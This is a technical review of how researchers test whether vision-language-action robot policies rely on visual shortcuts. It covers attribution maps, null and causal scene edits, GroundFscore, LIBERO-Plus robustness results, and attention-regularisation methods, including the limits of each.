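A clean map can show that a policy has no visual shortcut only if several premises hold. Researchers can check some of these premises directly, but to check the others they need to know which cues to look for.

| Premise | Can researchers test it? |
|---|---|
| Regions with low values have little influence on the action | Largely, by masking them separately and together |
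| The analysis covers every input and every part of the action | Yes, by listing them and repeating the analysis for each |
| The display doesn't hide weak influences that add up | Yes, by reporting the total for each region without a threshold |
| The policy uses the right property of the target | Only for properties they think of changing, such as colour or position |
| No cue affects the whole image | Only for cues they think of varying, such as lighting or viewpoint |
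| The examined moments and scenes represent the robot's later work | For familiar conditions, by random sampling, but not for conditions they can't foresee |

Researchers use maps because they don't know which of many possible cues to test. But to rule out a shortcut based on the target's properties or on whole-image cues, they already need a list of possible cues, which the map can't provide. This makes the reasoning circular. They can still support a narrower claim, for example that changing the tablecloth doesn't alter the policy's behaviour in a particular set of scenes.

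A clean map can still be useful evidence if maps usually give a warning when there is a shortcut. Let d be the proportion of policies with a shortcut whose maps give a warning, and f the proportion of policies without one whose maps also do. Then

odds of a shortcut after a clean map = odds before × (1 − d) / (1 − f)

Suppose the chance of a shortcut is 50% before anyone looks at the map. If d is 0.9 and f is 0.1, a clean map lowers it to 10%. If d is 0.5 and f is 0.3, a clean map lowers it only to 42%. If d equals f, so that warnings are equally common for policies with and without a shortcut, a clean map leaves the chance at 50%.

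These rates probably differ between cues, since an extra bowl is much easier to see on a map than a change in lighting. Researchers could estimate the rates by training robot policies with and without a planted shortcut and asking people who don't know the cue to judge the maps. The swapped viewpoints and backgrounds in *When Listening Becomes Easier* would suit this test, because the robot's behaviour already shows which policies follow the cue.

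## Which tests on the robot and its inputs can confirm or refute a suspected shortcut?

If an attribution or attention map highlights the tablecloth, researchers can test whether the policy relies on it by changing the scene and watching what the policy does. The most informative changes are those where they already know the correct action. Shi and colleagues hid the target, which leaves the robot with no correct action. This test can show that a policy needs to see the target, but not whether the policy follows the target when it moves.

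### Two edits with known answers

A decisive test needs two edits. A null edit changes the suspected cue but not the correct action. A causal edit changes the true cause, and therefore the correct action, but not the cue. For the policy that picks up a cup beside a bowl, moving only the bowl is a null edit and moving only the cup is a causal edit. The table shows how far different policies would shift their reach after each edit.

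| Policy | Bowl moves 10 cm | Cup moves 10 cm |
|---|---|---|
| Follows the cup (correct) | 0 cm | 10 cm |
| Follows the bowl | 10 cm | 0 cm |
| Follows both equally | 5 cm | 5 cm |
| Ignores the camera | 0 cm | 0 cm |
| Follows any object that moves | 10 cm | 10 cm |

Only the correct policy passes both tests. A policy that ignores its camera passes the first test perfectly, and can even succeed in the training scene if the cup rarely moves there. A policy that follows any moving object passes the second test but would fail as soon as someone moved the bowl.

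A robot can also fail a causal edit because it never learned to reach the cup's new position. Moving the cup and bowl together checks for this. If the robot then succeeds, it can reach that position, so its failure when only the cup moved must have another cause.

*CUPID* (2025) describes a real-robot task in which the background colour can conflict with the feature that should determine the robot's movement. The robot has to pull a book from a shelf, horizontally if nothing lies on top of it and vertically if another book does. In the training data, each movement occurred more often with a different background colour. The policy succeeded only 44% of the time, because with a white background it often pulled horizontally despite the stacked book, which then fell.

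A second method in the same experiment, which trained classifiers to distinguish failed from successful states, attributed the failures to the stacked book instead of the background. The stacked book was present in those failures, so a test needs to cover all four combinations of background colour and stacking to separate the two explanations.

### How GroundFscore combines the two edits

Liu, Sima and colleagues (2026), in *PERTURBOT*, combine both edits into a score called GroundFscore. The first part is the spurious response R, which measures how much the policy's action changes when it should stay the same:

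R = average over null edits of ‖π(edited) − π(original)‖ / ‖a*‖

Here a* is the demonstrator's action for the original input. The second part is the causal sensitivity S, the fraction of the required change that the policy makes:

S = average over causal edits of ⟨π(edited) − π(original), Δa*⟩ / ‖Δa*‖²

where Δa* is the change that the edit requires. After limiting both values to the range from 0 to 1, the method takes the harmonic mean of S and 1 − R:

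GF = 2S(1 − R) / (S + 1 − R)

Suppose the cup moves 10 cm and the robot's reach shifts 6 cm with it, so S is 0.6. An irrelevant object shifts a 20 cm reach by 4 cm, so R is 0.2. The score is 2 × 0.6 × 0.8 / 1.4, or 0.69. A policy that ignores its camera has R = 0 and S = 0, so it scores 0. An ordinary average of S and 1 − R would give it 0.5.

Liu and colleagues compute the score from 100 held-out observations, without running the robot. They test separately for shortcuts based on visual cues, familiar nouns in the instruction and habitual movements. For the visual score, an image editor adds an object away from the gripper's path (the null edit) or moves the target (the causal edit). They find the required change by comparing two expert recordings that start from the same state, one under each condition. They use the same initial noise for the edited and unedited images.

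The score measures a policy's reliance on a cue only indirectly, because its two parts use different scales. R is relative to the whole action, while S is relative to the required change. A policy that follows the cup and bowl equally has S = 0.5 when either object moves 10 cm. On a 40 cm reach, its R is 0.125 and its score is 0.64, but on a 10 cm reach, both are 0.5. S also ignores movement at right angles to the required change, so a gripper that moved 10 cm to the right as required and 10 cm too high could still get the maximum S. Reporting R, S and the displacements avoids these ambiguities.

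### What happened on the real robot

PerturBot, the training method that accompanies the score, edits irrelevant objects into the wrist camera's images, adds detailed captions, and includes segments of random and failed movements, each labelled with what the robot actually did. In the tests, the robot had to put a named object in a named container, with six objects and three containers on the table. All the policies below started from π0.5.

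| Training | Visual GroundFscore | Chose an object near the wrist camera | Task success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 demonstrations | 0.28 | 68% | 42% |
| 1,000 demonstrations | 0.29 | 66% | 48% |
| 500, with image noise and dropout | 0.33 | 60% | 44% |
| 500, without the wrist camera | 0.16 | 12% | 26% |
| 500, with added wrist-view objects only | 0.51 | 36% | 52% |
| 500, with all of PerturBot | 0.62 | 20% | 84% |

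Each percentage comes from 50 trials. Full PerturBot reduced failures caused by an object near the wrist camera from 34 to 10 and raised successes from 21 to 42. Much of the gain in successes came from the captions and extra movements, since the added objects alone produced only five more successes.

Doubling the demonstrations hardly changed the visual score or the failures. When Liu and colleagues increased the number of demonstrations further, from 125 to 1,000, ordinary training raised success from 30% to 48%, but failures caused by the nearby object only fell from 74% to 66%. This would be expected if the extra demonstrations contain the same correlation as the first ones. With PerturBot, the same increase reduced these failures from 38% to 14%.

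The policy without a wrist camera shows why the null edit isn't enough. It chose the nearby object least often, but when the instruction named an object, it chose that object in only 48% of trials. The ordinary policy chose the named object in 88% of trials but was easily distracted. Full PerturBot chose the named object in 90% of trials.

Liu and colleagues tested whether GroundFscore predicts failures in rollouts by comparing 36 trained policies, from 12 training methods with three random seeds each. GroundFscore's rank correlation with avoiding shortcut-related failures was 0.72 (95% interval 0.49 to 0.86). The correlation was lower for task success (0.31), 1 − R alone (0.44) and S alone (0.38). Ranking by 1 − R also put the policy without a wrist camera above the ordinary one.

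The researchers deliberately provoked the failures, using the same kinds of shortcut as the edits, so the correlation doesn't show that the score would predict failures from other kinds of cue. Some policies had also trained on images with artificially added objects, which could make them less sensitive to the edited images used for the score. But the rollouts used physical objects, so familiarity with editing artefacts can't explain why the robot was distracted less often.

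### Rollouts with changed backgrounds, lighting and viewpoints

Most robustness benchmarks change the scene and record only whether the robot succeeds. The results are easier to interpret when researchers change one factor at a time, as Xie and colleagues did with the wall and the tabletop.

*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) applies this approach on a much larger scale, with 10,030 variants of the LIBERO tasks. Each variant changes the camera, the robot's starting position, the instruction, the lighting, the background, the image noise or the layout of the objects.

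The layout tests include a null edit, which adds irrelevant objects, and a causal edit, which moves the target. For several policies, including π0, the null edit reduced success only slightly, while the causal edit reduced it much more. Fei and colleagues infer that the policies had memorised where the targets usually stood. With the null edit alone, the same policies would have appeared to focus on the right object. However, a lower success rate doesn't show where the robot reached instead, and some failures could come from difficulty reaching new positions.

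The strength of a null edit also matters. Fei and colleagues drew their added objects from a set of 416. Chavan and colleagues instead chose distractors that matched the target in colour or shape, and these caused far more failures.

A robot may also keep working after a change such as new lighting because it relies on a camera view that the change hardly affects. New lighting lowered OpenVLA-OFT's success rate by 11 percentage points, but the drop was 27 points for a version without the wrist camera. When Fei and colleagues replaced the fixed camera's images with black frames, three policies with wrist cameras still succeeded 43–67% of the time. With both views black, success was close to zero.

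By late 2026, policies scored much higher on LIBERO-Plus, but most still did considerably worse than on the original LIBERO tasks. *MachEmbodied-U0* (2026) reports that one policy scored 99.0% on LIBERO and 82.5% on LIBERO-Plus. *ZimaBlue* (2026) reports 86.7% on LIBERO-Plus after training only on standard LIBERO, though new viewpoints were still a major weakness. *ΔWAM* (2026) reports the highest total among these recent results, 87.8%, after training on the official demonstrations. Its success rate with changed backgrounds was 94.1%.

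Results from *Leap-VLA* (2026) and *RoboSeed* (2026) illustrate how the total can hide very different weaknesses. None of the policies in this table were trained on the changed scenes.

| Policy | Total | Lighting | Background | Camera |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 69.6% | 88.7% | 93.3% | 56.4% |
| *Leap-VLA* | 69.2% | 53.5% | 55.6% | 77.2% |
| *RoboSeed* | 80.0% | 94.9% | 94.1% | 65.7% |

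OpenVLA-OFT and Leap-VLA have almost the same total score, but new backgrounds and lighting affect Leap-VLA far more. The paper attributes this to overfitting to the colours and brightness of the training images. The result is consistent with reliance on the background, but poor visibility of the objects could also explain it.

A high background score doesn't rule out poor performance on new tabletops, because LIBERO-Plus puts wall and tabletop textures in the same category. The policy in *RoboSeed* failed on 64 of the 1,076 background variants. If half the variants changed the tabletop and those accounted for all the failures, the policy's success rate on new tabletops would be about 88%. *RoboSeed* warns that the categories differ in difficulty, so comparing them doesn't establish what caused the failures.

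*ELMO* (2026) identifies another problem with these comparisons. Even when a change doesn't involve language, the benchmark's instruction field can include text from the file name, such as a camera identifier. *ELMO* removes this text before testing. If another study leaves it in, the policy receives an unusual instruction as well as a changed image, and either could cause a failure.

The evidence on combined changes is mixed. Xie and colleagues found that new distractors on a new table texture gave 50.0% success, similar to the 52.8% for the new texture alone. In simulation, success with two changes was within 6% of success with the harder one for 16 of 21 pairs. Fei and colleagues found that OpenVLA-OFT did worse under combined changes than the separate effects would predict. Their measure is negative when

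s₁₁ × s₀₀ < s₁₀ × s₀₁

where s₀₀ is success without changes, s₁₀ and s₀₁ are success with one change, and s₁₁ is success with both. For Xie and colleagues' texture and distractors, the prediction would be 0.528 × 0.806 / 0.917, or 46%, slightly below the 50% they observed. Whether changes compound seems to depend on the policy and the factors, so separate tests can't replace a test of the combination a robot will actually face.

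### Editing sensitive regions while the robot works

BYOVLA, short for "Bring Your Own VLA", uses null edits to repair a camera image before the policy acts on it. Hancock, Ren and Majumdar (2024), in *Run-time Observation Interventions Make Vision-Language-Action Models More Visually Robust*, describe the procedure:

1. A vision-language model lists the objects and background areas that the task doesn't need, and a segmentation model finds them in the image.
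2. The system blurs each irrelevant object, or adds noise to each irrelevant background area, and measures how much the planned movement changes.
3. If the average change exceeds 2 mm for an object or 1 mm for a background area, the system removes the object from the image or recolours the background.

Hancock and colleagues tested BYOVLA with Octo, a small VLA, on the task of putting a carrot on a yellow plate. Octo succeeded 67% of the time in a clean scene. Adding five irrelevant objects lowered its success rate by 40 percentage points. BYOVLA restored the rate to about its original level, but removing every irrelevant object from the image did not. Hancock and colleagues suggest that Octo was used to some clutter and that heavy editing made the images less natural. With OpenVLA, each approach recovered 20–25 of the 40 points lost.

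Changing the highlighted regions improved the robot's behaviour, which is stronger evidence than a map alone that those objects had contributed to the failures. But BYOVLA doesn't include a test that moves the target, so its results can't show whether the repaired policy follows the target or repeats a familiar movement. The carrot's position varied by only 1–3 cm between trials, less than the width of the open gripper.

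Hancock and colleagues also tried Grad-CAM in place of the masking step. Grad-CAM missed most of the objects that masking had found, and editing the regions it highlighted did not restore Octo's success. This is weak evidence against gradient maps in general, because they applied Grad-CAM only to a single middle layer and to the connections between instruction and image, rather than between action and image.

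The threshold is hard to choose because the method compares separately sampled actions, and Octo's actions vary slightly between samples even if an edit has no effect. The researchers first estimated a threshold of 5 mm from 60 other scenes, then lowered it to 2 mm after a few trials in their own kitchen.

### How many trials a test needs

A robot that never fails in a test can still have a substantial failure rate. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest failure rate that is still compatible with the result at 95% confidence:

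p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Trials without a failure | Highest compatible failure rate |
|---|---|
| 12 | 22.1% |
| 20 | 13.9% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 299 | 1.0% |

Xie and colleagues ran 12 trials for each new table texture, background or set of distractors. Even if all 12 trials with one texture had succeeded, the true failure rate for that texture could still have been as high as 22%.

These limits apply only to the conditions in the test. A hundred trials with one new tablecloth or one arrangement are weak evidence about other tablecloths or arrangements. LIBERO-Plus instead uses one trial per variant, which gives a good estimate for a category as a whole but almost no information about any particular variant.

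To find out whether a change causes failures, researchers can test the robot from the same starting positions with and without the change. Only the positions where the outcomes differ are informative. Suppose the outcomes differ at six positions, and at all six the robot fails only with the change. If the change had no effect, the chance of all six differences going in the same direction would be 2/2⁶, or about 3%. With five positions, it would be about 6%.

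### When a change in the action affects the outcome

Scores such as GroundFscore measure the immediate change in the planned movement, but the effect on the outcome depends on whether later steps amplify or correct that change. Suppose each later step multiplies an error by g. If g is 1.1, a 1 mm error grows to 17 mm after 30 steps, which can be enough to miss a handle. If g is 0.9, a 50 mm error shrinks to 2 mm over the same number of steps.

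Kim, Nah and Lee (2026), in *RACE*, take account of how much error each moment tolerates when they choose between saved versions of a policy. They look up similar moments in successful recordings and measure how much the actions differ. From these differences they set a threshold η for each moment, which is wide when the arm moves through free space and narrow when it places an object precisely. A deviation δ from the recorded action then receives the score

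w = exp(−max(0, δ/η − 1))

A deviation of 10 mm scores 1 with a threshold of 20 mm, because it is within the normal range, but only exp(−3), or about 0.05, with a threshold of 2.5 mm. The method combines the scores for position and rotation and multiplies the results over time, so one serious error also lowers the weight of everything after it.

On eight simulated tasks, this score had a correlation of 0.83 with success, compared with −0.22 for the average squared error on the same held-out demonstrations. The score isn't a test for shortcuts, because the held-out demonstrations can contain the misleading cue. Similar thresholds could help researchers judge whether a null edit's effect is large enough to matter, but researchers still need rollouts to make the final decision.

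### A worked check

In a hypothetical example, a policy has learned to pick up a cup from a table with a brown cloth. On a masking map, a narrow strip along the cloth's left edge covers 5% of the image but receives 25% of the attribution. The analyst discovers that the operators always moved the cup and cloth together, so the cup stood the same distance from that edge in every demonstration.

The analyst suspects that the policy uses the edge to locate the cup. To test this, she photographs several arrangements with the robot in the same starting pose and gives the photographs to the policy with the same initial noise. She then runs 20 rollouts for each arrangement, using the same 20 starting positions. The gripper tolerates an error of about 2 cm.

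| Change to the scene | Correct change in reach | Policy's change in reach | Successful rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 cm | 0 cm | 19 of 20 |
| Cloth with a new pattern | 0 cm | 0.2 cm | 18 of 20 |
| Cloth moved 6 cm | 0 cm | 4.5 cm | 3 of 20 |
| Cup moved 6 cm | 6 cm | 1.5 cm | 2 of 20 |
| Cup and cloth both moved 6 cm | 6 cm | 6 cm | 18 of 20 |

The new pattern hardly affects the robot, so the analyst would have dismissed the map's highlight as a false alarm if she had stopped there. Moving the cloth alone shifts the reach by 4.5 cm, and the gripper misses the cup by that distance. Moving the cup alone shifts the reach by only 1.5 cm, so the gripper again misses by 4.5 cm. The robot succeeds when both move together, which shows that it can reach the new position.

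The policy therefore gets about three quarters of its information about the cup's position from the cloth and one quarter from the cup. The rollouts confirm that this reliance on the cloth affects success. At 16 of the 20 starting positions, the robot succeeds with the cloth in its usual place and fails after the cloth is moved, and the reverse never happens. If moving the cloth had no effect on success, a result this one-sided would occur about once in 33,000 experiments.

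If the robot had instead reached for the same spot when the cloth moved and shifted its reach by 6 cm when the cup moved, the analyst could have rejected her suspicion for these arrangements. Twenty successful rollouts with the cloth moved would still have been consistent with a failure rate of up to 13.9%.

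## Does training a policy to attend to the right regions remove the shortcut?

In attention regularisation, researchers train a policy until its attention map concentrates on the gripper and the target. If this makes a robot more reliable in unfamiliar scenes, that is some evidence that the map measures something that affects behaviour, although the extra training also changes other parts of the network.

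Once the map is a training target, it is no longer independent evidence of whether the policy uses a shortcut. A clean map lowers the odds of a shortcut only if clean maps are rarer among policies that use a shortcut than among those that don't. Training on the map largely removes that difference, because almost every policy then has a clean map.

Three results therefore need separate evidence: the map looks better, the robot succeeds more often in changed scenes, and the misleading cue no longer affects its actions. A robot that still follows the cue can succeed more often because it has improved at the task in general.

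Training a policy to attend to the right regions is an older idea than VLAs. *Pay Attention!* (Abolghasemi, Mazaheri et al., 2019) used instructions such as "move the red bowl to the left" to direct a policy's attention to the object it had to move. The robot regularly recovered from bumps that made it drop the object, while a version without attention almost never did. The robot with attention also coped with many visual disturbances.

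### The loss and its loopholes

Attention regularisation adds a second term to the usual training loss:

total loss = action error + λ × map error

The constant λ sets how much the map counts. One version of the map error comes from Sun, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Foveated Perception for Mitigating Shortcut Learning in Robotic Foundation Models*:

map error = Σ_j (a_j / Σ_m a_m − g_j / Σ_m g_m)²

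Here a_j is the policy's average attention to patch j, and g_j is that patch's value in a reference map of the relevant regions.

Because this loss squares each patch's error, it barely penalises a policy for using a cue spread over many patches, such as a tablecloth's colour. Suppose 10% of the attention is on the background. If it all falls on one patch, that patch adds 0.1², or 0.01, to the squared error. If it spreads evenly over 230 patches, they add only about 0.00004 in total.

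A policy can also reduce the map error while still using the cue, because information about the bowl can reach the policy through the cup's token.

### Human gaze as the reference map

In *GABRIL*, Banayeeanzade, Bahrani and colleagues (2025) recorded where people looked while playing 15 Atari games and driving in CARLA, a driving simulator. The reference map marks each gaze point with a blurred spot, and points from neighbouring frames with weaker, wider spots. The policy's map is the average strength of the activations in its last convolutional layer.

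They prove that misleading cues don't affect a policy if two conditions hold: the cues don't influence the person's gaze, and the gaze map determines all the visual features the policy uses. They acknowledge that the second condition fails in practice. For example, a gaze map can show that a driver looked at a traffic light, but not whether it was red.

In the confounded version of the games, the screen also shows the previous action, as in de Haan and colleagues' experiments. The table shows each method's average improvement over behaviour cloning on the same version of the games, based on eight trained networks per game.

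| Method | Normal games | Previous action on screen |
|---|---|---|
| GRIL (also predicts the gaze point) | 5.2% | 12.8% |
| OREO (hides random objects, no gaze data) | 13.0% | 11.3% |
| GMD (uses gaze to decide which activations to drop) | 9.6% | 17.9% |
| GABRIL | 13.0% | 27.1% |
| GABRIL and GMD together | 22.7% | 32.7% |

GABRIL seems to have weakened the shortcut without removing it. It helped most where the misleading cue was present, but that improvement doesn't show whether the shortcut was gone. A better indication is the share of its normal score that each method kept when the previous action was on the screen. Averaged over the published scores for the 15 games, behaviour cloning kept 70% and GABRIL kept 78%. In Demon Attack, both lost more than 60% of their normal score.

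In CARLA tests without planted cues, GABRIL raised the driving score by 8.2% on familiar routes and 8.5% on unfamiliar ones. Banayeeanzade and colleagues didn't test manipulation, and they note that the method doesn't address the copycat problem.

### Reference maps from a vision-language model

*AutoFocus-IL* (Gong, Bahrani and colleagues, 2025) replaces the gaze data with automatic labels. A vision-language model describes the task and lists the objects in sampled frames from a demonstration. A detector locates these objects, and the vision-language model selects those that matter for the demonstrator's next action. The reference map g has a blurred spot at the centre of each selected object, plus fainter spots from earlier frames.

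The added loss penalises activations ψ outside those spots:

λ ‖(1 − g) ⊙ ψ²‖

where ⊙ multiplies the two maps position by position. This penalty has a loophole of its own. If training halves every activation and doubles the weights of the next layer, the penalty falls to a quarter, but the action stays the same.

For the confounded driving test, Gong and colleagues drew icons at the top of each frame that showed the previous braking, steering and throttle. They report these driving scores, where higher is better:

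| Training | Icons | Familiar routes | Unfamiliar routes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | No | 47.8 | 12.2 |
| AutoFocus-IL, current frame only | No | 49.8 | 16.0 |
| AutoFocus-IL | No | 62.4 | 30.2 |
| AutoFocus-IL, current frame only | Yes | 34.9 | 12.6 |
| AutoFocus-IL | Yes | 44.7 | 26.8 |

AutoFocus-IL had the highest score in all four settings, ahead of several methods that use human gaze. Without icons, its lead over the best gaze-based method was only 2.2 points on familiar routes and 1.7 on unfamiliar ones, less than the standard errors of its own scores. Most of its gain over behaviour cloning disappeared when the reference map used only the current frame, so the gain depends heavily on how the map is built.

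The icons still lowered AutoFocus-IL's score by about 18 points on familiar routes, which suggests that the policy continued to use them there. The 3-point drop on unfamiliar routes is within the margin of error.

Gong and colleagues also trained a WidowX robot arm to lift a carrot and pull a pot, with 100 demonstrations per task. Behaviour cloning succeeded in 7 of 20 rollouts in plain scenes and 1 of 20 in scenes with background distractors, while AutoFocus-IL succeeded in 15 and 13 respectively. The gap with distractors is too large to plausibly be chance, but its cause is less clear. They don't report moving the distractors independently of the target, so behaviour cloning may have followed a distractor or learned less from cluttered images. Behaviour cloning also did poorly in the plain scenes, where nobody had deliberately added a cue.

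### A nearly perfect map and a remaining weakness

Sun and colleagues applied attention regularisation to larger policies. Their method, Artificial Foveated Perception (AFP), first trains a small network on human-labelled masks to predict the relevant regions from an image and an instruction. Its predictions then serve as the reference map during fine-tuning of the policy. The robot doesn't need the small network afterwards.

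The evaluation covered eight simulated tasks, with 500 demonstrations each. The changed scenes had three to five irrelevant objects scattered on the table. In the results table, overlap measures how closely π0.5's attention matches masks labelled by a person, where 1 is a perfect match. Success rates are averages over the eight tasks.

| Fine-tuning of π0.5 | Overlap, familiar scenes | Overlap, added objects | Success, familiar scenes | Success, added objects |
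|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.170 | 0.159 | 83% | 41% |
| With AFP | 0.934 | 0.916 | 88% | 71% |

Average success with added objects also rose for the other three models tested, by 23 to 30 percentage points. On a real robot arm in changed scenes, π0.5 succeeded in about 80 of 150 rollouts with AFP, compared with 40 of 150 without it.

The high overlap mainly confirms that the training worked, since the loss rewarded attention to regions of this kind. It also reveals little about the remaining failures. With AFP, the added objects hardly changed the overlap but still lowered success by 17 points. With ordinary fine-tuning, the overlap was almost as stable, but success halved.

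The added objects were absent from the simulated training scenes, so these tests measure robustness to unfamiliar clutter rather than reliance on a particular cue. One real-robot task comes closer to testing a learned cue, because the right-hand door of a cabinet was always closed in training and open in the changed scenes. Success in the changed scenes rose from about 7 to 16 of 30 rollouts, but stayed below the 21 of 30 with the door closed.

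Sun and colleagues found that the gradients of the map loss and the action loss often conflicted, meaning that a step that improved the map would have increased the action error. AFP removes the conflicting part of the map gradient, which it did in 11,152 of 20,000 training steps (56%). They take this as a sign that the two goals often conflict, but two unrelated gradients would also conflict about half the time.

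### Learning where to attend without a reference map

*Attentive Feature Aggregation* (Tsagkas, Sochopoulos and colleagues, 2025) adds a small attention layer with a trainable query to a frozen, pretrained vision network. The layer learns which patch features to pass on using only the action error. Its attention map is not directly trained to highlight the right regions, so it is better evidence about the policy than a supervised map.

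The simulation tests covered 14 vision networks on ten tasks. The layer raised average success in familiar scenes only from 63.1% to 66.4%, but it tripled success for some networks when the tabletop texture or lighting was new. It didn't help two others, CLIP and a standard vision transformer. In familiar scenes, a real robot putting a box into a can scored 85.0% with the layer and 87.5% without it. With up to seven distractors, it scored 75.0% with the layer and 17.5% without it.

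The share of attention on the robot and the task's objects had a correlation of 0.81 with success in changed scenes. The correlation combines two kinds of attention map. For policies with the new layer, the map shows what the layer learned to select for the task. For the others, it shows attention inside the vision network, which stayed frozen during the robot's training. Some of the correlation may reflect the difference between the two groups of policies.

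*Attentive Feature Aggregation* cautions on its project page that more focused attention maps don't imply complete robustness. With one vision network, the layer still gave some attention to the robot's shadow. A shadow can help a policy judge where the arm is, but only while the lamp stays in the same place. Moving only the lamp would test whether the policy relies on the shadow.

### Letting a person correct the map

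*GuidedAttention* (Murooka, Nakajo and colleagues, 2026) makes the map a required step between the image and the action. For each demonstration, a person clicks on a few important points in the first frame, such as the end of a cable and the base of a pole, and a tracking program follows them. The policy learns to predict these keypoints and bases its actions on them and the joint positions. A person can correct the keypoints once before a rollout.

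The default version passes each keypoint to the action network as a long feature vector f. A linear layer computes the keypoint's position from this vector as p = Af + b. A second version passes only the position to the action network. The table shows average success on three simulated tasks, with each average based on 90 rollouts.

| Policy | Familiar scenes | New table pattern | New pattern and object positions |
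|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary diffusion policy | 67.8% | 54.4% | 28.9% |
| Default, uncorrected | 83.3% | 45.6% | 34.4% |
| Default, corrected | 84.4% | 76.7% | 67.8% |
| Position only, uncorrected | 84.4% | 70.0% | 38.9% |
| Position only, corrected | 87.8% | 81.1% | 63.3% |

Correcting the keypoints changes the map but leaves the trained network and the scene the same, so the rise in success rate from 45.6% to 76.7% is strong evidence that the keypoints affect whether the robot succeeds. However, this effect follows from this policy's design and doesn't show that attention maps in other policies have the same influence.

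Without correction, the default version did worse on the new table pattern than a diffusion policy with no attention training. The position-only version did much better, possibly because a feature vector can carry information about the table as well as the keypoint's position. Supervising where a policy looks doesn't control what other information it takes from that location. In the corrected version, a person avoids the problem by supplying the right location, but the uncorrected policy remains sensitive to the pattern.

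### Comparing actions with and without the object

*Policy Contrastive Decoding for Robotic Foundation Models* (2025) describes a method that leaves the trained policy unchanged. At each step, it removes the target from the image, fills the gap with plausible background, and compares the policy's action probabilities for the original image o and the edited image ô:

new probability of a ∝ π(a | o) × [π(a | o) / π(a | ô)]^α

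A larger α gives more weight to actions that become likelier when the object is visible.

Suppose a policy gives a probability of 0.4 to reaching for the cup and 0.6 to reaching for the cup's usual place. With the cup removed, the probabilities are 0.1 and 0.9. With α = 1, the new values are 0.4 × (0.4/0.1) = 1.6 and 0.6 × (0.6/0.9) = 0.4, or 80% and 20% after scaling, so the robot now favours the cup.

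But if the policy follows only the bowl beside the cup, removing the cup changes nothing. Both ratios are 1, and the method leaves the error unchanged. The method can therefore strengthen a policy's existing use of the target but can't correct a policy that ignores the target completely.

On nine simulated tasks, the method raised average success from 16.8% to 25.3% for OpenVLA, from 13.8% to 17.9% for Octo and from 63.9% to 69.6% for π0. It also improved OpenVLA in simulation and π0 on a real robot when the brightness, distractors or table texture changed. According to the paper, the method doesn't prevent policies from learning shortcuts during training.

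### Evidence that is still missing

The table compares what these studies report about the first two results, a better map and higher success.

| Method | Did researchers score the policy's own map? | Did success rise in changed or confounded scenes? |
|---|---|---|
| GABRIL | No, they show examples | Yes |
| AutoFocus-IL | No | Yes |
| Artificial Foveated Perception | Yes | Yes |
| Attentive Feature Aggregation | Yes | Yes, for most vision networks |
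| GuidedAttention | No, they show examples | Yes, except for the uncorrected default version on a new table pattern |
| Policy contrastive decoding | No, and the map for a given image can't change | Yes |

None of them shows that a shortcut is gone. A direct test of AutoFocus-IL would display the braking icon on a clear road and measure whether the car slows down. *When Listening Becomes Easier* ran this kind of test for task scrubbing.

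Most of the studies also don't compare their methods with data augmentation, which varies the training images without supervising the map. Tsagkas and colleagues avoid augmentation because of its cost on real robots, but they cite earlier work in which policies trained from scratch with augmentation were competitive with those using pretrained vision networks. In Chavan and colleagues' tests of ACT, augmenting with pasted-in distractors worked slightly better than attention supervision when the receptacle stayed in place, but clearly worse when it moved. PerturBot greatly reduced distraction by changing only the training data. Without an augmentation baseline, the gains from GABRIL, AutoFocus-IL and AFP don't show that supervising the map is necessary, or that it works better than varying the images.
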